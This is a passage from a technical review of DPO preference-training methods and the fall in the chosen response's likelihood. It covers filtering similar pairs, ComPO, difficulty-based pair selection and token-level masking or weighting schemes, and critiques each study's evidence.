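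Pairs of two refusals give clearer evidence of harmful displacement than pairs of two non-refusals. In the refusal pairs, the chosen response is always a refusal, so the labels never favor compliance. In the non-refusal pairs, the labels favor one way of complying over another, and training on them could lower the refusal rate even without displacement.

### What filtering achieved

Razin and colleagues scored every pair with the length-normalized version of CHES and kept the 5% with the lowest scores. They compared DPO on this subset with DPO on all the pairs, with DPO on all the pairs plus a supervised term that raises the chosen log-probability, and with DPO on "gold" pairs. The gold responses came with SORRY-Bench and were human-labelled outputs from a varied set of models, some with safety training and some without.

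DPO on the filtered pairs raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. The supervised term also kept the refusal rate from falling, but raised it by less. On the gold pairs, the refusal rate did not collapse and the chosen responses became more likely.

The supervised term was at a disadvantage in this test because it raises the likelihood of every chosen response, including those that comply with an unsafe request, and Llama's data probably had many of these. Filtering removed most of the pairs containing them, because pairs with matching labels tend to have high similarity scores. The comparison therefore doesn't show that filtering works better than a supervised term when the chosen responses are all good.

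Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results. Keeping more than that lowered the probability of the chosen responses and the refusal rates, as training on the full data had. The table may explain this limit. If at most 9% of Llama's pairs contain one refusal and one non-refusal, then at least two fifths of a 15% subset must be pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals, and a large enough subset would consist mostly of such pairs.

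A simpler rule that keeps a pair only if the judge gave its two responses different labels might therefore work as well. This rule needs no embeddings because the labels already exist. The main comparison does not include it, so the experiment can't show how much the embeddings add beyond the labels.

It also lacks a run on a random 5% of the pairs. With the same number of passes over the data, training on 5% of the pairs gives the model a twentieth of the updates, which would limit any fall. Fewer updates can't explain why refusals rose, but they may explain part of the difference between the results on the filtered and the full data.

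The refusal rate on unsafe prompts does not measure helpfulness, and a model that refused everything would score 100%. Razin and colleagues point out that they made no attempt to preserve helpfulness, which makes the original fall in refusals more striking. The same omission makes the rise after filtering weaker evidence that the model improved.

### The cost of discarding most of the data

Filtering out pairs in which both sampled responses are refusals loses little, because the model already refuses those prompts most of the time. But filtering also removes pairs in which neither response is a refusal, and these come from prompts that the model usually answers, where it most needs training. The remaining prompts are mostly ones that the model refuses inconsistently, so any improvement on the prompts it usually answers has to come from generalization.

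Trainers could replace one of the two responses instead of dropping the pair. The gold data is in effect an example, since responses from different models are more likely to include both a refusal and a non-refusal. Drawing more samples from the same model can also help. If a model refuses a prompt 90% of the time, two samples have an 18% chance of including both kinds of response, and 16 samples have an 81% chance. Razin and colleagues suggest using CHES to select distinct pairs from a pool of candidates.

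In the refusal data, the similar pairs contained little that the trainers wanted the model to learn, so the experiment tested filtering under favourable conditions. Filtering could do much more harm in mathematics, where near-identical pairs may be the most instructive and would be among the first removed. Razin and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves general instruction following. Keeping 5% of UltraFeedback's roughly 61,000 pairs would leave about 3,000.

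### Applying the filter step by step

1. **Run the model once over the data.** The trainer runs the model that they are about to train over each prompt with the chosen response, and again with the rejected response. This takes no gradient computation. For each response, they save only the average of its hidden embeddings, $\bar h^+$ or $\bar h^-$.

2. **Compute the score.** The length-normalized CHES score uses only these two averages, and it can be rewritten as

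$$\langle\bar h^+,\bar h^-\rangle-\|\bar h^+\|^2=-\tfrac12\|\bar h^+-\bar h^-\|^2+\tfrac12\big(\|\bar h^-\|^2-\|\bar h^+\|^2\big)$$

If the two averages have the same norm, the score is minus half the squared distance between them, so it is zero for identical responses and falls as the averages move apart. Pairs of nearly identical responses therefore rank near the top, whereas the raw CHES score can rank them in the middle.

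3. **Choose a cut-off.** The trainer sorts the pairs and keeps those with the lowest scores. A cut-off between 5% and 15% worked for the refusal data, but the right share depends on how many distinct pairs a dataset has. The scores also depend on the model, so a different model needs a new ranking.

4. **Check the chosen log-probability.** After training on the kept pairs, the trainer compares the average chosen log-probability with its value before training, preferably on held-out pairs as well. If it has fallen, they can lower the cut-off and train again. Since displacement can be benign, they should also look at what the model now writes. In the refusal experiment, the refusal rate served this purpose.

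### ComPO: a different update for low-margin pairs

Filtering also discards whatever useful comparisons the removed pairs contain, which motivates ComPO, the method in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*. The trainer first runs DPO without the low-margin pairs, which the paper calls noisy, and then runs ComPO on those pairs for 100 steps.

ComPO changes only the output layer, which holds the token unembeddings. In Mistral-7B this layer has 0.13 billion parameters. Each step works as follows:

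1. The algorithm generates 1,600 to 1,800 small random changes to these parameters, depending on the model.
2. For each change, it checks whether the chosen response becomes more likely and the rejected response less likely. A change succeeds only if both happen.
3. It adds up the successful changes, subtracts the others, and scales the result to length one. Then it sets the smallest entries to zero, which leaves about 1% of them for Mistral-7B.
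4. It moves the parameters in this direction, by a distance proportional to the share of successful changes. If at most 20% succeeded, it skips the update.

The gradients used earlier show what this procedure does on average. For a small enough change, success means that the change has a positive inner product with $g^+$ and a negative one with $g^-$. If $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients, a random change succeeds with probability $\varphi/360°$, and the successful changes point on average along

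$$\frac{g^+}{\|g^+\|}-\frac{g^-}{\|g^-\|}$$

This gives the gradients exactly the same weights as at the centre of the disentanglement band, which is also the target of Chen and colleagues' reward calibration. Moving in this direction raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, unless the gradients point the same way.

Success becomes rarer as the gradients become more alike. Perpendicular gradients give a success rate of 25%, and a cosine of 0.31 gives 20%. ComPO's threshold therefore tends to filter out pairs whose output-layer gradients have a cosine above about 0.31, even though the method is meant to help with similar pairs.

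The paper's success counts also show that a small margin is a poor sign of similarity. For ten low-margin pairs, the average number of successful changes ranged from 242 to 591. If these runs used 1,600 changes, the paper's setting for Mistral-7B, then the angles between the gradients ranged from about 54° to 133°, so some pairs had gradients pointing in largely opposite directions, and three of the ten pairs fell below the 20% threshold.

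A single update is also a very rough estimate of the ideal direction. A combination of 1,600 random directions in a space of 130 million dimensions has a cosine of at most about 0.004 with any given direction. Setting small entries to zero can improve the estimate if the ideal direction is concentrated in a few parameters. But most of the remaining entries may be there by chance, since about 1.2% of the entries of a random vector of this size would also exceed the threshold for Mistral-7B.

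The paper proves that a basic version of the method converges, but the proof assumes a smooth function that decreases exactly when a change succeeds. No such function exists for similar pairs. If a change makes both responses more likely, neither it nor its reverse succeeds, so the function must have the same value before and after. Unless the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, such changes cover a whole range of directions. A smooth function that is constant in all of them has zero gradient, so it can't decrease when a change succeeds. The support for ComPO therefore comes from its experiments.

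The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent. The last column gives the results after adding the ComPO stage to the model in the previous column.

| Model | DPO, all pairs | DPO, no low-margin pairs | With ComPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Base | 9.71 | 9.41 | 11.66 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 24.14 | 23.89 | 26.17 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 4.14 | 4.28 | 5.39 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32.59 | 32.92 | 35.79 |

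ComPO raised the score on all four models, but at least one of the gains looks too large. Mistral-7B-Instruct's score of 26.17 matches the best of five runs in the paper's ablation study, where the average was 25.02 with a standard deviation of 0.91. With that average, the gain over plain DPO shrinks from 2.0 points to 0.9. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark judged by a model, Mistral-7B-Instruct fell from 14.4% to 10.5%. The paper suggests that the model's shorter answers may explain this, as Arena-Hard does not control for length.

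ComPO's results also barely depended on whether the DPO stage had included the low-margin pairs. In runs with 3,300 random changes per step, ComPO scored 27.03% when it started from a Mistral model trained on all the pairs and 27.14% from one trained without the low-margin pairs. These results support adding a ComPO stage after DPO, but not excluding low-margin pairs from DPO. The main comparisons also don't apply ComPO to the other pairs, so they don't show whether using the low-margin ones matters.

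The paper also tracked the likelihoods of individual pairs. In one run on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the chosen log-probability rose from −46.761 to −46.728 and the rejected one fell from −47.410 to −47.520. Both moved in the intended direction, but very little. DPO can lower the log-probability of a long response by tens of units, and a gain of 0.03 would barely offset such a fall.

A newer version of ComPO samples responses from the model during training and takes smaller steps when the model drifts too far from the reference model. It also revisits batches that earlier produced enough successful changes. On three smaller models, these additions raised all the reported scores by 0.7 to 6 points. The newer version selects pairs by the same rule, so the gains do not show whether a small margin identifies similar pairs.

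### Two studies that select pairs by difficulty

Several groups select preference pairs by difficulty, assuming that pairs of the wrong difficulty waste training or damage the model. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, recommend dropping the difficult pairs, while Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend keeping only those. Both groups report better models from the selection they recommend.

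Gao and colleagues split the dataset in half at random, train a model with DPO on each half, and compute each pair's DPO loss under the model that was not trained on it. They do this with three different splits, which takes six training runs, and use the average of each pair's three losses as its difficulty. Their method, Selective DPO, trains on the pairs with the lowest average loss, from easiest to hardest. For UltraFeedback they keep 50% of the pairs.

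Qi and colleagues filter pairs by the implicit reward gap $\Delta r$, the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss. It equals $\beta$ times the difference between the model's margin and the reference model's margin. They compute it with an existing preference-trained model, using the same model before that training as the reference. They then train a different model on the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps.

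Both studies rank pairs by the gap $\Delta r$. Gao and colleagues use the held-out loss $-\ln\sigma(\Delta r)$, which falls as the gap grows. If both studies computed the gap with the same model, their rankings would be identical, and they would keep pairs from opposite ends.

Gao and colleagues found that Selective DPO achieved a higher length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 than DPO on all the pairs: 27.1% versus 15.1% for Mistral-7B, and 24.9% versus 18.2% for Llama-3-8B. Flipping the labels of the 40% most difficult pairs did not remove the harm they caused, which suggests that wrong labels are not the main reason for it. Larger models could be trained on more of the difficult pairs, and the best share of pairs to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one.

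The gains are smaller in the other study, in which Qi and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 model on parts of four datasets. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Dataset | Smallest gaps, 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.92 | 16.58 | 17.84 |
| Skywork | 20.56 | 19.60 | 18.13 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.41 | 17.53 | 18.44 |
| RLHFlow | 19.85 | 18.57 | 18.74 |

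Choosing pairs by gap beat choosing them at random by 0.9 to 1.3 points. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 18% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and no single difference in the first two columns is convincing. But the pairs chosen by gap did better on all four datasets, so there may be a small real gain.

Qi and colleagues argue that pairs with a small gap produce the largest gradients, because the weight $c$ in the DPO update is larger when the gap is smaller. This is true for the model that computes the gap, but the model they then train starts out equal to its own reference model, so every pair begins with the same weight, $\beta/2$.

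They also rank gaps by signed value, so negative gaps come first. A negative gap means the selecting model has moved towards the rejected response. Their theory treats such pairs as undesirable and covers only gaps of zero or more. If more than a tenth of the pairs have a negative gap, all the pairs they keep will have one.

The studies contradict each other less than they seem to, because they measure difficulty with different models. In Selective DPO, a high loss means that a pair conflicts with what the model learned from the other half of the same dataset. In the other study, a small gap means that a pair conflicts with the preferences of a separately trained model. A pair that conflicts with a separate model's preferences may well teach a new model something useful, though neither study tests this explanation.

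Neither group tested the other's method. Qi and colleagues' method did better than a baseline called SDPO, for which they cite Gao and colleagues. But they describe SDPO as selecting pairs by the model's margin and a reward model's uncertainty, which is not how Selective DPO works. They also kept 10% of the pairs for SDPO, while Selective DPO keeps 50% of UltraFeedback.

**Difficulty and similarity.** If two responses are nearly identical, training usually changes both log-probabilities by about the same amount, so the gap is close to zero and the held-out loss is close to $\ln 2$, or 0.69. Many pairs of unrelated responses also have a gap near zero, because the model has learned nothing that separates them, so a small absolute gap does not identify similar pairs. The table shows where each selection rule would put a near-identical pair.

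| Rule | Pairs kept | Place of a near-identical pair |
|---|---|---|
| Length-normalized CHES | Lowest 5–15% | Score near 0, among the first dropped |
| ComPO | All, with low-margin pairs in a separate stage | Usually low-margin, unless the model strongly prefers one of the differing tokens |
| Selective DPO | Lowest 50% of held-out losses | Loss near 0.69, dropped if the held-out models get more than half the pairs right |
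| Implicit reward gap | Smallest 10% of gaps | Gap near 0, dropped if the selecting model gets more than a tenth of the pairs wrong |

Selective DPO and the reward-gap rule would thus both tend to drop near-identical pairs, although they select from opposite ends of the ranking. They differ mostly in how they treat pairs that the selecting model gets wrong, so the conflict between them is little evidence for or against removing similar pairs.

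Neither group reports the chosen log-probability before and after training in its main results. Gao and colleagues show that the model trained with Selective DPO gives its own generated responses a higher probability than the DPO model does, but this does not show whether the probability of the chosen responses in the data rose or fell. Selective DPO could have worked by preventing displacement or for an unrelated reason.

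Both forms of selection were associated with worse results in mathematics or reasoning. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems each model solved.

| Model | DPO | Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 30.4 | 14.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.8 | 80.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 54.8 | 48.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 44.4 | 43.7 |

Gao and colleagues give two reasons for the large drop on Mistral-7B. Mathematical examples are often difficult, so the filter removes them. The model also often gave the correct answer in a conversational style that the test did not accept. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% brought the score back up to 28.6%.

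Qi and colleagues also trained reward models on their selected pairs and tested them on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. On its reasoning subset, models trained on the selected 10% did worse than models trained on the full data for all four datasets. The largest drop was on Skywork, from 83.5% to 61.4%. A model trained on a random 10% of Skywork scored 63.4%, so the smaller amount of data explains most of that drop.

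If near-identical pairs are common in mathematical data, rules that drop them could partly explain these losses. Testing this would require no new training. For each pair in the existing selection runs, researchers could record the normalized edit distance, length-normalized CHES score and gap, then compare how many of the most similar pairs each rule discarded in mathematics and in other subjects.

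## Masking or down-weighting the tokens that two responses share

Instead of discarding similar pairs, a trainer can change how much each token counts in the loss. In the gradient analysis, the shared tokens after the first difference can lower the chosen response's likelihood, while the differing token raises it. Giving those shared tokens less weight should therefore reduce the fall in likelihood while keeping the comparison between the two responses.

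### Two designs from 2024

Yuan and colleagues suggested two potential remedies, one of which keeps all the tokens and divides each response's gradient by its own norm. This puts the update at the centre of the disentanglement band, like the one that ComPO estimates for the output layer, so to first order the update cannot make the chosen response less likely. The method takes more computation than plain DPO, because the trainer has to compute the two gradients of every pair separately before adding them. The closest test is the reward calibration of Chen and colleagues, which aims at the same ratio and steadied the chosen log-probability in most runs.

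The other remedy is a sparse mask. The model learns a score for each token, and only tokens that score above a threshold count toward the margin. Training also penalizes the number of tokens kept, so the mask tends to keep only those that distinguish the two responses, such as "positive" and "negative" in the sentiment sentences.

A learned mask is trained to minimize the same loss as the model, so it can lower the loss without the model learning anything more. It can do this by keeping the chosen tokens that have already gained probability and the rejected tokens that have already lost it. At the start of training, the model equals the reference and every token's log-ratio is zero, so only the sparsity penalty affects the mask, and it favours keeping fewer tokens regardless of which ones they are.

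SparsePO (Christopoulou and colleagues, 2024) also learns sparse token masks, but its loss differs from Yuan and colleagues' loss. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (Saini, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used it as a baseline. SparsePO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 51.1% with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, compared with 49.7% for DPO, and 51.4% with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 50.4% for DPO. These gains are about one to two times the reported uncertainty of a single score.

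### Masking an exact shared prefix

*Marco-o1 v2* applies a fixed mask only to the tokens before the first difference between the two responses. Its pairs come from a tree search over reasoning steps for each problem, so a correct path and an incorrect one often begin with the same text. The chosen response is a path to the right answer, and the rejected response is an incorrect path whose shared opening with the chosen one is as short as possible.

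The mask sets the log-probabilities of the common prefix to zero in both responses. As the gradient analysis showed, these terms already cancel in the DPO margin. They also cancel in conservative DPO, the variant the paper uses, which allows for some wrong labels but still depends only on the margin. Masking an exact prefix should therefore have no effect, but the scores changed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 model as the researchers added techniques one at a time. Multi-IF tests instruction following.

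| Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME | Blocksworld planning | Multi-IF, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 87.4 | 51.4 | 15.0 | 12.4 | 76.6 |
| DPO | 86.2 | 41.8 | 8.3 | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| With shorter chosen paths, conservative DPO and a supervised term | 86.8 | 48.6 | 10.0 | 8.6 | 78.9 |
| With prefix masking as well | 87.2 | 51.0 | 8.0 | 12.6 | 77.2 |

The researchers added masking last, on top of the three other changes, and did not test it on plain DPO, so the experiment can't isolate the mask's effect on DPO itself. Adding the mask raised four of the paper's seven scores and lowered three. The gain on MATH500 was 12 problems out of 500, which could be due to chance.

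If the effect is real, the supervised term may explain it, because that term has no rejected counterpart to cancel its prefix tokens. If the training code applied the mask to this term too, the prefix would lose its supervised training and the remaining tokens would probably count for more. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, would also make the two copies of the prefix differ slightly, but the differences should average out.

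The mask also does not cover the shared tokens that the gradient analysis identifies as the problem. In the paper's example, the two solutions diverge and later end in "answer is: 23 cm" and "answer is: 28 cm", and the repeated words keep their full weight. The results cover accuracy and the share of problems left unanswered, but not the log-probability of the chosen responses. Plain DPO raised the share of MATH500 problems left unanswered from 5.4% to 31.8%, and with the full recipe it was 5.8%.

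*Think Less, Locally* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes LoCo, which moves the shared prefix into the prompt so that the loss does not score it. LoCo looks for points where a reasoning model keeps deliberating after it already has what it needs, freezes the text up to each point, and samples eight new continuations. The shortest correct one becomes the chosen response, and the model's original continuation becomes the rejected one.

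For DPO, scoring only the continuations is mathematically the same as scoring the whole solutions, because the shared prefix cancels. LoCo changes the data, so that both responses start from a point where stopping early is possible. It shortened a 7-billion-parameter model's answers by 42–45% on mathematics and 23–36% on code, while accuracy held steady or improved. LoCo is meant to shorten reasoning, and these results do not show whether the chosen continuations became more likely. In every pair, the chosen continuation is at least 300 tokens shorter than the rejected one, and this difference can itself lower the chosen likelihood.

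### Separate weights for shared and differing tokens

In *TD-DPO*, Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) treat shared tokens throughout the response, not only at the start. They train models to play the therapist in Chinese-language dialogues with autistic children. They want to remove sycophancy, which here means affirming a child's wrong answer or following the child off topic.

To build each pair, GPT-4.1 writes a wrong or evasive reply by the child, and the therapist model answers it. If the answer is sycophantic, it becomes the rejected response, and GPT-4.1 edits it as little as possible into a chosen one. Otherwise it becomes the chosen response, and GPT-4.1 edits it into a rejected one. An expert removed unsuitable pairs, which left 912 for training and 182 for testing. The responses average about 15 characters. Despite the instruction to edit as little as possible, the paired responses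 are not near-identical, and their similarity by edit distance is only 37% in the training set.

TD-DPO finds the longest stretch of text that the two responses have in common, repeats the search on the text to either side, and labels every token as shared or differing. In the rejected response, it gives differing tokens a weight of 2 and shared tokens a weight of 0.5. Every token in the chosen response keeps a weight of 1.

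The toy model from the gradient analysis illustrates the effect of masking or down-weighting shared tokens. The differing token has probability 0.5 in the chosen response and 0.3 in the rejected one. Each of the 100 shared suffix tokens has probability 0.9 in the chosen context and 0.8 in the rejected one. The table gives the change in the chosen response's log-probability, in units of $\eta c$.

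| Weighting | Differing token | Each suffix token | Whole response |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.8 | −0.02 | −1.2 |
| Shared tokens masked in both responses | +0.8 | 0 | +0.8 |
| TD-DPO, rejected weights 2 and 0.5 | +1.22 | 0 | +1.22 |
| Rejected weights 1 and 0 | +0.8 | +0.02 | +2.8 |

With these probabilities, a weight of one half balances the upward push from the chosen response against the downward push from the rejected one. In general, the balancing weight is $(1-p^+)/(1-p^-)$, where $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the token's probabilities in the chosen and rejected contexts.

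Weighting only the rejected response also keeps the terms for a shared prefix from cancelling, because the chosen copy counts fully and the rejected copy counts half. The remainder rewards the model for making the prefix more likely, so it acts as a supervised term on shared text. In this respect, TD-DPO is similar to losses that directly reward the chosen log-probability.

Lai and colleagues tested three models after supervised fine-tuning on real therapy dialogues. The table shows the percentage of test replies that GPT-4.1 judged free of sycophancy. The last two columns are for the Qwen model. They show the share of repeated four-token sequences in its replies and the negative log-likelihood of real therapists' replies, where higher means less likely.

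| Training | Llama3-Chinese-8B | Yi-1.5-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | Repetition, % | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 61.0 | 63.7 | 58.2 | 0.98 | 2.25 |
| DPO | 78.6 | 79.7 | 86.8 | 4.13 | 2.71 |
| OTPO | 78.6 | 79.7 | 90.1 | 1.93 | 3.55 |
| TD-DPO | 88.5 | 89.0 | 92.3 | 0.33 | 2.51 |

OTPO gives more weight to the parts of the two responses that are similar in meaning, so its results on the Qwen model complicate the idea behind TD-DPO. On that model, OTPO came within four test replies of TD-DPO, and it scored slightly higher, 91.2% to 90.7%, with DeepSeek-V4 as the judge. On the other two models, OTPO did no better than DPO.

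Both DPO and TD-DPO made real therapists' replies less likely, but negative log-likelihood rose about two fifths less under TD-DPO. These replies are not the chosen responses of the training pairs, so this is only indirect evidence of displacement. Lai and colleagues also measured how far the likelihood of the reference replies in the sycophancy test moved from its value under the supervised model, separately for differing and shared tokens. The likelihood of the differing tokens moved by nearly the same amount under both methods, while that of the shared tokens moved further under DPO. If those references are the chosen responses of the test pairs, as they appear to be, this comes close to measuring displacement directly.

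At the end of the reference reply, the DPO model also gave the end-of-response marker a much lower probability than the supervised model did, while TD-DPO stayed close to the supervised model. Both responses end with this marker, so it is a shared token that comes after their last difference. A fall in its probability would explain why the DPO model's replies were nearly twice as long as the supervised model's and more repetitive.

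Lai and colleagues found evidence against fully masking shared tokens. Their best results came from a weight of 2 on the tokens that differ and 0.5 on the shared tokens, and sycophancy increased again as the shared weight approached zero. They report that masking the shared tokens in both responses led to the same conclusion. They suggest that shared tokens keep the model from drifting.

That explanation is plausible. In the toy model, masking does no harm because each position has its own scores, so the suffix's scores don't change. In a real model, learning from the differing tokens also changes the probabilities of the shared ones, and a loss that ignores the shared tokens doesn't reflect that change. If shared tokens get zero weight only in the rejected response, the model can also reduce the loss by making shared text more likely, without learning what separates the two responses.

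In a separate experiment, Lai and colleagues built the pairs without asking for minimal edits, and every method did worse. TD-DPO fell from 92.3% to 87.9% and DPO from 86.8% to 84.1%. These are differences of only eight and five replies out of 182, but they suggest that making pairs less alike does not help.

### Masking the most common tokens

Finding shared spans requires aligning every pair. Saini and colleagues' Frequency-Hard DPO uses a simpler rule that ignores position. It counts how often each token occurs in the responses of the first 4,000 training pairs. Token types that make up more than 0.2% of the total are left out of the margin. The model still reads the masked tokens, and their probabilities can still change through the shared parameters.

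The rule relies on the overlap being concentrated in a few token types. Saini and colleagues count a token as shared if it occurs in both responses, regardless of position, so two unrelated answers that each contain "the" ten times share ten tokens. In HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between assistant replies, 69 token types account for 55.1% of all response tokens and 85.9% of the tokens shared within pairs. The overlap is less concentrated in UltraFeedback, where 50 to 53 types, depending on the tokenizer, account for 36–41% of response tokens and 47–52% of shared tokens.

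To check that shared tokens carry little preference information, they had the reward model PairRM pick the better response in each HH-RLHF pair. Its choice matched the human label 67.8% of the time on full responses, 61.4% after they deleted the shared tokens, and 51.7%, barely above chance, when they kept only the shared tokens. Deleting the same number of tokens at random gave 56.7%.

Each training pair consists of the best and worst of five responses sampled from the model itself for an UltraFeedback prompt, according to another reward model. The table compares length-controlled win rates in percent.

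| Model | Test | DPO | Frequency-Hard DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 49.7 | 52.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Arena-Hard | 52.1 | 53.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 50.4 | 53.1 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Arena-Hard | 34.9 | 36.5 |

The gains are consistent, but they depend on a narrow choice of threshold. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama scored 53.1% with about 50 token types masked, 48.2% with about 25, and 42.7% with about 100, compared with 50.5% for plain DPO. Masking the 25 most common types therefore lowered the win rate by 2.3 points, whereas it should have brought part of the benefit if common tokens simply interfered with learning. Either the method is fragile or these runs differed in some other way.

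The control with randomly chosen tokens is also of limited use, because 50 types drawn at random from a vocabulary cover hardly any of the text. Masking them gave 50.2%, close to DPO. A fair control would mask as many token occurrences as the method it is compared with, and Saini and colleagues distinguish the number of types from the share of text they cover.

They also measured the cosine between the chosen and rejected gradients at checkpoints of a DPO run. Leaving out the common tokens lowered it at every checkpoint. That shows less overlap in what the loss trains on, but it does not show that the whole chosen response gains probability. Let $a^+$ and $a^-$ be the gradients of the retained tokens and $f^+$ that of the masked tokens in the chosen response. The change in the full chosen log-probability is proportional to

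$$\langle a^+,\,a^+-a^-\rangle+\langle f^+,\,a^+-a^-\rangle$$

The lower cosine concerns only the first term. The second term can be negative, and nothing in the loss counteracts this. The results are judged win rates, reward scores and gradient cosines, so we cannot tell from them whether the method reduces displacement.

A mask based on frequency can also remove the tokens that distinguish the two responses. Saini and colleagues used UltraFeedback responses to compute the list of tokens to mask for the Qwen2.5 tokenizer, and the list includes the digits 0 to 5. This tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so if the chosen solution gives 102 and the rejected one gives 112, the mask removes the only digits that differ, 0 and 1. The method suits general conversation, where they tested it, better than near-identical pairs in mathematics.

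### Weighting rejected tokens by their gradients

Whether two tokens are the same word says little about whether penalizing one harms the other. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, criticize an earlier method, AAO, for this reason. AAO gives a token less weight if a close match occurs anywhere in the other response, so a wrong "2" in a calculation counts as shared if the correct solution has a "2" somewhere else. GAW-PO instead compares gradients, which depend on context. It works as follows:

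1. The trainer attaches a small set of extra parameters to the frozen starting model and uses them only to compute gradients, since gradients over all parameters for every token would cost too much.
2. For each pair, they add up the gradients of the chosen tokens, dividing each by $2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability. This keeps a few surprising tokens from dominating the sum. They also average these sums over the whole dataset.
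3. For each rejected token, they take the inner product of its gradient with the pair's sum and with the dataset average, and keep the larger value, $s_t$. A large positive value means that penalizing the token would also push down preferred text.
4. They turn the values into weights, $w_t=\sigma(-s_t/\max_{t'}|s_{t'}|)$, where the maximum runs over the tokens of the same rejected response.
5. They train the full model with DPO, multiplying each rejected token's log-ratio by its fixed weight. Chosen tokens keep a weight of 1.

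The weights on rejected tokens can only range from 0.27 to 0.73, because the input to $\sigma$ is always between −1 and 1. Every rejected token therefore loses at least a quarter of its penalty, although Dutulescu and colleagues describe the weights as approaching 1, the value DPO uses, for tokens that conflict with the chosen response. Tokens that the model predicts confidently have small gradients and scores near zero, so their weights are close to 0.5.

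GAW-PO therefore redistributes the penalty among the rejected tokens and also cuts the total penalty roughly in half. A constant weight of 0.5 would halve the penalty without any gradient computation. It would raise the ratio $d^+/d^-$ from 1 to 2, which is enough to make both responses more likely in the example with norms 2 and 3. The gradient scores are worth computing only to the extent that GAW-PO outperforms the constant weight.

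Dutulescu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on about 209,000 English single-turn pairs from the dataset OLMo's developers used for preference training. Across 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, code and question answering, GAW-PO scored on average 0.97 points higher than DPO and 0.65 points higher than the best competing method. When they lowered $\beta$, which loosens the tie to the reference model, DPO got much worse while GAW-PO kept improving. A weaker penalty on rejected responses would produce some of that robustness by itself. These benchmark results measure accuracy and do not show whether the chosen responses kept their probability.

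The weights also reflect the model as it was before preference training. As the rejected responses become less likely, their gradients tend to grow, so a token that was harmless to penalize at first may cause interference later. TAB-PO's token barrier avoids this by using the model's current probabilities, but it acts on chosen tokens instead of rejected ones.
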